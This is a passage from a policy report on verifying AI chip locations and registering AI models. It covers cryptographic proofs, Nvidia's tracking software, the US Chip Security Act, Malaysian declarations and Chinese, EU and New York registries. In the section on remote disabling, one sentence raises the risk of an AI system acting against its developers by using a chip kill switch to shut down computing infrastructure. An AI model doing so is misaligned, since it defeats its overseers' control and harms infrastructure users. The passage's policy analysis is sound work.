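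Nuclear inspectors already have "information barriers", which confirm that a warhead has the declared properties without revealing its design. Sastry and colleagues imagine an AI version that gives a regulator a single yes or no. That would protect secrets very well, but the regulator wouldn't know what had gone wrong after a "no", and would have nothing else to check if a compromised device answered "yes".

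### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that hides them but prevents the developer from swapping in different ones later. The developer then runs the model and turns the calculation into equations. The proof shows that the hidden weights and all the intermediate results satisfy those equations. The checker doesn't need the weights and tests the proof at random points that the developer couldn't choose, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing.

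Alder Labs could use such proofs to show that an answer came from its registered model. The proof wouldn't depend on a chip vendor's honesty, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives as an advantage over secure hardware. The disadvantage is the computation needed to produce the proof.

The cost of proving that a model was run correctly has fallen quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all the calculations of a model with 32 billion parameters on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights. They also cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whose most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. A registry that relied on such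 proofs would need safety tests of that version.

The largest workload is in Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights. Solberg reports that this rival system proved a run of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The table compares FlashProve with other systems, but the costs come from different hardware and settings, so they show only the rough scale.

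| System and task | Largest model | Reported cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM, running a model | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable, running a model (not zero-knowledge) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve, running a model | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Solberg |
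| VeriLoRA, one step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times the step itself | Xia and colleagues |

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer, and a commitment can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs before the developer has to replace it. The design in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) keeps the weights hidden however many proofs the developer issues, but it needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter. For a model of Maverick's size, that is about 12.8 terabytes, 16 times as much as the weights take up at 16 bits each.

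Developers can work much faster by proving only a sample of a model's calculations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks random paths through the network. Committing to the calculations of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But each sampled proof contains some of the model's actual weights, so developers give up some secrecy for the speed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers instead, and reached 70 billion parameters in a single run. Sampling can miss small changes. If a checker picked 8 of a model's 80 layers at random, it would miss a change to one layer 90 per cent of the time.

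Proving how a developer trained a large model is still far from practical. If full training had the same overhead as VeriLoRA's fine-tuning, the 104-day run on 10,000 H100s from the earlier example would take those chips about 285 years to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore have the developer prove the finished model's score on a test instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the developer can't tune the model to it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove.

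A method like this could support the test results in a registry entry, but not the training compute or the amount of data, which determine whether many models have to register. No proof can show that the hidden records are complete, either. A company could prove that its secret list contains fewer than 10,000 chips while keeping another 5,000 off the list.

### The dispute over the H20

Hardware that protects one side's secrets can look like spying equipment to the other. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. The US government had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks before the summons. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from US experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled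 remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any backdoors.

A claim about what such chips could do isn't evidence that anyone had built a backdoor into the H20. But buyers can't easily check Nvidia's denial, because Nvidia writes the firmware and can change it with updates. CSIS says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because of similar concerns about US control through its software.

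A chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to disable it. A timing check only needs the chip to reply, and the chip can keep working whether or not anyone runs the check. Someone who broke into a service that only checks location would learn where the chips were but could not turn them off. To disable a chip remotely, the manufacturer has to add a command that the firmware obeys or a licence that the chip must renew. Sastry and colleagues describe a licence whose expiry would stop or slow the chip. They warn that criminals or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes could misuse it to shut down computing infrastructure, and think it may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

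China's suspicion still has some basis, because a government could require location checks first and add ways to restrict chips later. According to CSIS, the early version of the Chip Security Act required location checks and a study of further measures, such as slowing chips down, that could become compulsory within two years. But it also prohibited features that disabled a chip without due process. The 5G proposal discussed earlier goes further, since a chip that failed its location check would pause until it passed.

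Nvidia could make the difference easier to verify by letting buyers' own experts examine the location firmware and by putting the location function in a component that cannot stop the chip. Buyers would also need a way to confirm that later updates hadn't changed this.

### Client confidentiality in Malaysia

Some of the information regulators want belongs to an operator's clients. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry didn't yet have details of data centres' China-based customers, although the new US rule on remote access was in force. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had confidentiality agreements with them.

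Under the US rule, if one of these operators refuses to describe its clients, its chip supplier may have to presume a forbidden use, but if the operator answers, a client may sue. Confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires, so Malaysia's planned disclosure law could protect operators who give clients' names to their own government. It may not protect them if they give the same names to an American chip supplier.

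Tan wants a secure and confidential channel through which the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. This would work for operators who know their clients but can't name them. It would help less with colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other people's equipment. Tan says these companies may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips, so the authorities would have to question the tenants as well.

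### Public or confidential

Other registries usually publish some information and restrict the rest. McKernon and colleagues point out that the EU publishes how companies classify and label their chemicals, but keeps full compositions and manufacturing processes secret. The IAEA restricts most of its database of nuclear material to authorised staff and member states, because a public list of quantities and locations would help thieves.

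McKernon and colleagues would keep a model registry almost entirely confidential, partly because private registries "face less public scrutiny". That is a poor reason, because without scrutiny officials could ignore a false entry from a favoured company or use the records against a critic. Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse chip records, and recommend internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers, access to the courts and public reports on the regulator's activities.

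A confidential registry could still publish how many entries it holds, how many it has inspected, how many were wrong and what penalties followed. If the registry covered enough companies, none of these figures would help someone find a cluster or copy a model. It could also release training compute after a few years, when it would be less useful to competitors. Outside researchers could then compare old entries with what later became known about the models, and an official who had accepted an obviously false figure would eventually have to explain why.

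## What has been put in place to track chips

Neither the United States nor Malaysia had a full chip registry in early December 2026. The evidence comes from bills, official documents and news reports from or about those two countries, so it wouldn't reveal a registry that another government, such as China's, kept to itself. The two countries do have partial records and plans for more. A company, Nvidia, holds one of the most detailed records.

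### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to keep large numbers of chips running well, and doesn't mention smuggling in its description of the service. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see all its chips together. The readings cover power use, temperature, errors, the condition of the connections between chips, and how busy each chip is. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it sends.

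A regulator would find the last of those readings especially useful, because it would show utilisation, which a count of chips can't. But the readings come from software on the customer's own server, so a dishonest customer could try to alter them, and could learn from the published code what a normal report looks like.

The check on a chip's identity is stronger because it uses attestation. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, and another Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, and customers can also run it on demand.

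However, attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can only monitor the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Its evidence is therefore weakest for many of the chips Nvidia sold before it had a tracking requirement.

Passing the check shows that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. Customers can view their chips grouped by physical site or cloud location, but Nvidia doesn't explain how the software confirms that the site is correct. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's tracking software infers location from network delay. If so, its accuracy depends on how many landmark servers Nvidia uses and how close they are to the chips.

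### How many chips it covers

There is no up-to-date estimate here of all the Nvidia data-centre chips in use, but two rougher figures suggest that the more than 100,000 chips Nvidia counts as monitored are a small share. Nvidia says its own cloud service alone runs "hundreds of thousands" of chips, and CNAS estimated that about 1 million export-controlled chips were already outside the United States in 2023. Even if all the monitored chips were abroad, they would equal only about a tenth of that older total, and some probably aren't, since one early customer was Lambda, an American cloud company.

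The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November should raise the number. It applies to cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still where they should be. The software requirement doesn't cover American neoclouds, or foreign universities and manufacturers that buy chips for their own use.

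Nvidia keeps the records. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, they would help the US government mainly during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, when Nvidia could use the software to verify which chips a customer has and where they are. This gives officials much narrower access than a registry would, because they could not search every customer's chips for a missing one or compare the records with factory output.

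TechRadar also notes that Nvidia hasn't said how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to companies that don't comply. An obvious penalty would be to stop supplying them. That would matter to a neocloud that wants next year's chips, but not to a shell company set up to receive one large shipment and pass it on.

At least one of Nvidia's business partners expects customers to accept the software if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a regional base in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. But he feared that the new US export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and delay customers who had already passed background checks.

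Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. This may improve the company's checks, but Nvidia will still be investigating customers whose orders it wants.

### The Chip Security Act

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an earlier US plan to control where AI chips went, would have extended export restrictions to countries around the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and moved to rescind it, according to Townhall. Officials would have learned much more about who was buying chips by licensing sales to many more countries. But a licence describes a planned sale, so they would have needed further reports to learn where the chips were a year later.

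The Chip Security Act deals more directly with tracking. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, after a House committee on China concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) said that the bill would go into the Senate's version, along with two other chip bills. The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By 11 November the Senate's version contained all three bills, according to *US lawmakers push for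 tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

On 4 December, Eastland reported that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include the three bills in the final defence bill. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, who said the bills had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was very likely to become law.

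The most recent detailed draft available is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Huizenga offered to the House's defence bill on 28 June. The final version could differ from it. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Any of the following could count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips;
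- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks in which a chip replies to a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the draft are statements made by companies, not generated by chips. An American company could use this option only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from a large American cloud company in Malaysia but demand location checks from a new local company.

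Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) did not list alternatives to location signals, but by July the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted audits, inventories or certifications. Exporters could therefore comply without any location signal if the Commerce Department allowed it. This flexibility weakens the industry's objection that the technology is untested. It also means the law might require little more of Nvidia than the site visits and software the company has already announced.

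To address fears of remote control, the June draft states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a "kill switch" or physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than a ban because it leaves open whether Commerce could require either under its other powers.

### The deadlines

The table shows the deadlines in the June draft and when they would fall if the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, a date chosen only as an example.

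| Step | Deadline | Example date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires the mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
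| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate | 2 years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

During the first year, chips could be exported without any mechanism. The requirement would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it might never cover older chips that stayed with the same owner.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that these deadlines are far too long. Rehman has no legal training and says the analysis isn't deeply researched, but its main points match the bill's text. The May 2025 version allowed 180 days instead of a year for the first mechanisms, and one year instead of two for Commerce to assess stronger ones. It also required Commerce to mandate the stronger mechanisms it found appropriate ("shall"), while later drafts only allow it to ("may").

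Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random. This is a weakness in the wording, but Commerce could fix it in the regulations, because several unannounced visits a year would still be periodic.

The June draft is weaker in one respect than the March text that Rehman criticises. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or when someone had tampered with it. Under the June draft, the rule "may include" that duty. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to notify the government about suspected diversion. Negotiators had not yet made public the wording that will determine whether the enacted version requires this.

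Commerce could also waive the requirements altogether. It would first have to find that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers hadn't dealt with competition from foreign chips that the law didn't cover. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### A registry that Commerce could choose to keep

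A short enforcement clause in the June draft comes closest to a chip registry. It would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips with "the location and current end-user of each such product". Commerce could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing, guarding or exporting the chips to supply the necessary information. It could also verify who owned a chip and where it was.

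This would give Commerce most of what CNAS proposed in 2023, and Commerce could in principle include chips already abroad. But Commerce wouldn't have to keep the record. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. A treaty that limited a country's total computing power would need more, since the draft's requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

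The budget suggests that nobody expects a large registry soon. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That is little more than CNAS's estimate for one year of its full registry and inspection programme. The tasks it listed for the Chip Security Act were writing regulations, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. They did not include keeping a record of every chip or sending inspectors abroad.

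Exporters might pay for the audits, which would explain some of the difference. But officials would still need staff to read the results, compare them with other records and investigate discrepancies. Ten employees could do this for a few large customers, but they would struggle with a million chips, even if only 1 per cent of the entries needed checking.

### Malaysia's permits and its planned law

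Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of American AI chips since July 2025. The Straits Times gives the date as July 2026, but Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) says the controls began in 2025, after pressure from Washington to stop the chips from reaching China.

Trade permits create a record when an exporter declares that AI chips are leaving the country. These records don't show how many chips have arrived and stayed, or what has happened to them since. A smuggler can also avoid creating a record by describing the chips as something else.

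In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans to fill part of this gap. Companies planning data centres would have to disclose their operators, locations and electricity consumption, and how many graphics processors the companies were bringing into the country. Johari later told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that his ministry would also use the requirements to collect information about customers, according to an article that The Straits Times republished.

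These declarations would give quantities rather than list individual chips, but officials could check them against American exporters' reports of how many chips they had shipped to Malaysia. If exporters reported shipping 30,000 chips, Malaysian data centres declared 22,000, and permits covered the export of another 3,000, then 5,000 would be unaccounted for.

Electricity use is another check. A thousand H100s need about one megawatt, so a busy data centre with 20,000 of them should use roughly 20 megawatts. If it used only five, the chips might be idle, broken or gone, and an inspector would have reason to visit.

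However, Johari says that the duty will cover only processors subject to US export controls. A data centre could secretly send its H100s to China and replace them with chips from another country, which it wouldn't have to declare, and its electricity bill might hardly change. Including all AI chips would make comparing declarations with electricity bills more reliable, and would add little work for operators, who have to know what equipment they run anyway.

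Malaysia's digital ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The government has reason to avoid driving operators away, because data centres accounted for 35.2 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 123.5 billion ringgit.

### Which records would have exposed the smuggling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some of the company's chips had reached China improperly, according to a congressman's account of the closed hearing cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. His admission doesn't show how many chips were involved.

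Prosecutors have alleged some of the methods used to smuggle chips, but their accounts are not court findings. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable. Its report drew on a statement by the House committee on China, which was campaigning for the Chip Security Act at the time. The date and description fit the Super Micro case, in which the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers.

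At $40,000 per chip, the $510 million of servers in that case would have contained at most about 12,750 chips, and probably fewer, because the price of a server includes other parts. On the earlier example's assumptions, 12,750 H100s could train the 400-billion-parameter model in about 82 days, so smuggling on this scale is large enough to matter for the most capable models.

Neither a list of owners and addresses nor an inspection that relied on labels would have exposed the alleged scheme. An inspector who had each chip sign a random number might have exposed it, because an empty box can't produce a signature. If 12,750 chips had gone missing from a registry of a million, a random check of 300 would have had about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one.

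Fleet Intelligence could have helped in a different way if Nvidia had required it on the real servers. The smugglers would then have had to remove it, fake its readings, or risk it reporting the move. Removing it from thousands of chips at once would have been suspicious, but that would have helped only if someone at Nvidia had noticed that the reports had stopped and followed up.

The Justice Department brought a similar case in November 2025, when it indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Asianet Newsable). An American export record might have shown nothing wrong with such a shipment, because its first destination was permitted, so officials would also have needed a record of the chips arriving. If an exporter reported sending 2,000 chips to Malaysia and no Malaysian data centre declared receiving them, investigators could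 have started with the company named as the buyer. Malaysia's planned declarations would make this comparison possible, but Thailand would need similar declarations to close the other route.

Neither kind of record would have exposed Huawei's alleged use of another company, Sophgo, to obtain silicon from TSMC. The deception took place at the foundry, before there were any finished chips to track. The June draft of the Chip Security Act wouldn't have helped either, because it doesn't direct Commerce to apply its requirements to foundries that only make other companies' designs. To catch the deception, officials would have had to find out who controlled Sophgo's order.

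Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is under US investigation over possible export violations. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, allegedly channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed says it takes its legal obligations very seriously and welcomes government scrutiny. Johari initially saw no reason to investigate Speedmatrix, telling reporters that he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres (Reuters). He later said that Malaysian agencies were looking into the matter.

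A location check could have exposed Speedmatrix if it sent the chips to China, but if it kept them and rented them to Chinese companies, only a record of the renters could have done so. The Chip Security Act's optional record would list each chip's "current end-user", but the June draft doesn't define the term, so Commerce would have to decide whether it meant Speedmatrix or its customers.

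## What has been put in place to register models and developers

Governments have made more progress recording AI models than chips. China's record of models is the largest for which there is a count. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed its national filing procedure, and local officials had registered another 955 applications that use them (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

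Other schemes are newer, or ended before they had produced much, and not all of them record models.

| Scheme | What gets an entry | Who files | What the public can see | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, national filing | A generative AI service | The company providing it | Notices of filed services | 1,245 |
| China, local registration | An application that directly uses a filed model | The company offering the application | The model's name and number, shown in the application | 955 |
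| EU, notification | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Its developer | A list that the European Commission must publish | Unconfirmed |
| EU, high-risk database | An AI system with a sensitive use | Mainly the company selling it | Most of each entry | Duty postponed |
| US, 2023 executive order | A very large model or computing cluster | Its developer or owner | No public list | Ended in January 2025 |
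| New York, registration | A large developer | The developer | A list of developers | Due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, transparency reports | A released frontier model | Its developer | The report, on the developer's website | Duty starts on 1 January 2027 |

### China's three filing procedures

China began by registering algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that rules in force since March 2022 cover software that recommends, ranks, searches for or generates content, or that dispatches work. A second set of rules, from January 2023, covers synthetic voices, images and virtual people, and requires both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer it to users to file.

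Providers must file if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much compute was used for training. According to Convergence Analysis, the algorithm filing contains basic data, such as the provider's name and the field of use, and a self-assessment.

Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023, and officials now apply them through two further procedures. A company normally needs a national filing to offer the public in mainland China a model it trained itself, or an unfiled open model it runs on its own servers. If its app only calls a model that someone else has filed, the company registers the app with the local internet regulator.

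According to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？*, the national filing explains where the model came from, what data the company trained it on, what it can do and how the company controls content and other risks. The local registration identifies who runs the app, which filed model it uses and what service it provides. If a filed model had a serious fault, officials could use the local registrations to find the apps that depended on it.

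ABC Color points out in *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) that China's totals for generative AI services match neither the number of models developed nor the number of companies in the industry. One company could file a chatbot and an image generator separately, and 200 apps could use the chatbot's model.

The filings also reach models that run on people's phones. Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) reproduces a July notice about seven such services, including Apple Intelligence.

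### What China checks before a service can launch

A company has to assess the safety of its service before filing. The technical standard for these assessments, as published in 2024, requires a test on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. Without this last limit, a company could pass with a model that refused almost everything.

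The company can run these tests itself, so the scores are declared information until an official repeats the tests. Officials do seem to review the filings. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a news item on a Beijing city government press conference, reports that one-to-one guidance cut the average to two months. Beijing had by then completed filings for 216 large models. Two months is longer than officials would need just to stamp a form, and a service that has to wait for the result is close to needing a licence.

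Much of the review concerns a model's output. According to ABC Color, the 2023 rules require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content. A completed filing is therefore better evidence that a chatbot answers politically sensitive questions as the government wants than evidence that it can't help with a cyberattack.

Once an app is online, its operator has to display the name of the filed model it uses and the model's filing number, or the app's own registration number. Users can compare these with the official notices. But a dishonest operator could display the number of a well-known model and run a cheaper one, and users would need the tests described earlier to detect the switch.

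According to Mondaq's guide, writing new prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents normally leaves its status unchanged. Substantial further training can create a separate service that needs its own national filing, but the public rules don't specify how much fine-tuning is enough. Officials would look at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially and who controls the result. Two companies that had done the same fine-tuning could reasonably answer these questions differently.

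A model that a company uses only internally generally needs no filing of this kind, however capable it is.

China has a separate procedure for models that go abroad. In October 2026, MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said it had registered technology exports with the Commerce Ministry for the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek had also completed the formalities, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. So a Chinese model might be recorded both by the authority concerned with what it tells Chinese users and by the Commerce Ministry, which is concerned with who obtains it abroad.

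### The European Union's list and database

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a registry of powerful models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The Commission may therefore hear of a model during training, well before its release.

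The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first version. Developers that break the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

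Notification relies on developers to report their own training compute. Outsiders could compare the published list with independent estimates and ask about any model that seemed missing, but estimates that are off by a factor of two would rarely show whether a model near the threshold had crossed it.

The Act's database of high-risk systems covers AI with sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, only the tool needs an entry. In 2024, Convergence Analysis described the planned entries as mostly basic information, such as whom to contact about a system, and expected the database to work mainly as a directory alongside the Act's much more demanding requirements.

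The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to register recruitment tools, to December 2027 at the earliest.

### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required more technical detail than any later American scheme. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. Roughly 100,000 H100s provide that speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster could train a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold in about 29 days.

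Having two thresholds mattered because a developer with more time can train the same model on fewer chips. Alder Labs' fictional clusters have a peak speed of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, about a quarter of the cluster threshold. The company wouldn't have had to report them as clusters, but it would have had to report the model it trained on them, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Besides the reports described earlier on training, weights and safety tests, developers had to explain how they protected the training run and the weights from attack. Convergence Analysis judged in 2024 that no existing model had reached the threshold. But developers also had to report planned training, so early reports could have described models that didn't exist yet.

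The order didn't require the government to publish any of this. The Commerce Department hadn't finalised its proposal for quarterly reports when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the country had no public list that a later registry could build on.

### New York registers developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the clearest registration duty now being prepared in the United States. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers have until 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, to register.

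The duty applies to "large frontier developers", as defined in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced an earlier version of the law. A developer qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started training one that it intends to take past that level, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes fine-tuning and other later training.

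The registration clause, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids such a company to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

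The ownership question is unusually demanding for private companies, which have to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company, or one with a publicly traded parent, lists only owners of at least 50 per cent, and many such companies will have none.

Developers don't have to name their models in the statement they file in New York. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes hands or the reported facts change materially. As the clause stands, a developer could release ten models in those two years without adding anything to its statement. However, the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that runs the scheme, so New York could turn its register of developers into a register of models by changing the form.

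### Where New York's information about models goes

Information about particular models appears in transparency reports, which developers publish on their own websites when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The table shows where the facts in Alder Labs' earlier sample entry, and a few related ones, would appear under New York's law if Alder had enough revenue to count as a large developer.

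| Fact | Where it would appear |
| --- | --- |
| Legal identity and owners | Disclosure statement to the state |
| Release date, intended uses and restrictions | Transparency report |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summary in the transparency report |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Published safety framework |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Confidential summary to the state, normally every quarter |
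| Parameters, training data and training compute | No required document |
| Chips used, and where they were | No required document |
| Hash of the weights | No required document |

Nobody, therefore, has to report the facts that decide whether the law applies to a model. If Alder Labs claimed that its model took 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it wouldn't have to send New York that figure or the calculation behind it. The National Law Review advises developers to write a memorandum recording how they classified each model and what they assumed about computation. This would help an investigator, but only after somebody had become suspicious.

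The law also mostly lets large developers decide when a modified model counts as new and requires new disclosures from them. Each developer's safety framework has to explain how the company makes that decision. The framework is public, so outsiders can at least see what standard each company uses.

A register of released models would miss a developer's best model if the developer kept it private, but the developer's quarterly summaries to officials would still have to cover any assessment it made of the catastrophic risks from using that model. Under current state guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

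New York's registration requirement doesn't cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue. Suppose a company raises $5 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only internally. It doesn't have to register or send quarterly summaries, because its revenue is too low, and it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't released anything. It would have to report a serious safety incident, but New York might first learn of the model from that report. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would cover this company.

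### Who can see the New York records, and what happens to those who don't file

New York has to publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements. The clause requiring the list excludes their contacts' details but not their ownership details. Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's public-records law. The exemption doesn't mention disclosure statements, so a journalist could request one, and the state might have to decide which parts to withhold.

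Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

A company that doesn't file, or that files false information and doesn't correct it, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The company would also owe its unpaid share of the office's running costs, which registered developers split.

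Other failures carry larger penalties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The National Law Review treats these penalties as separate from the daily one. But the disclosure statement is arguably a required document too, and penalties under the registration clause come on top of any others in the Act. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

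The larger penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report serious incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the penalty clause sets no fine if the company does neither.

New York is still hiring the people who will do this work. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor named the first full-time employee of the responsible office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). A new state research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. That could eventually give New York some verified information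 about models, though the registration clause doesn't require anyone to check a disclosure statement.

### California and Illinois

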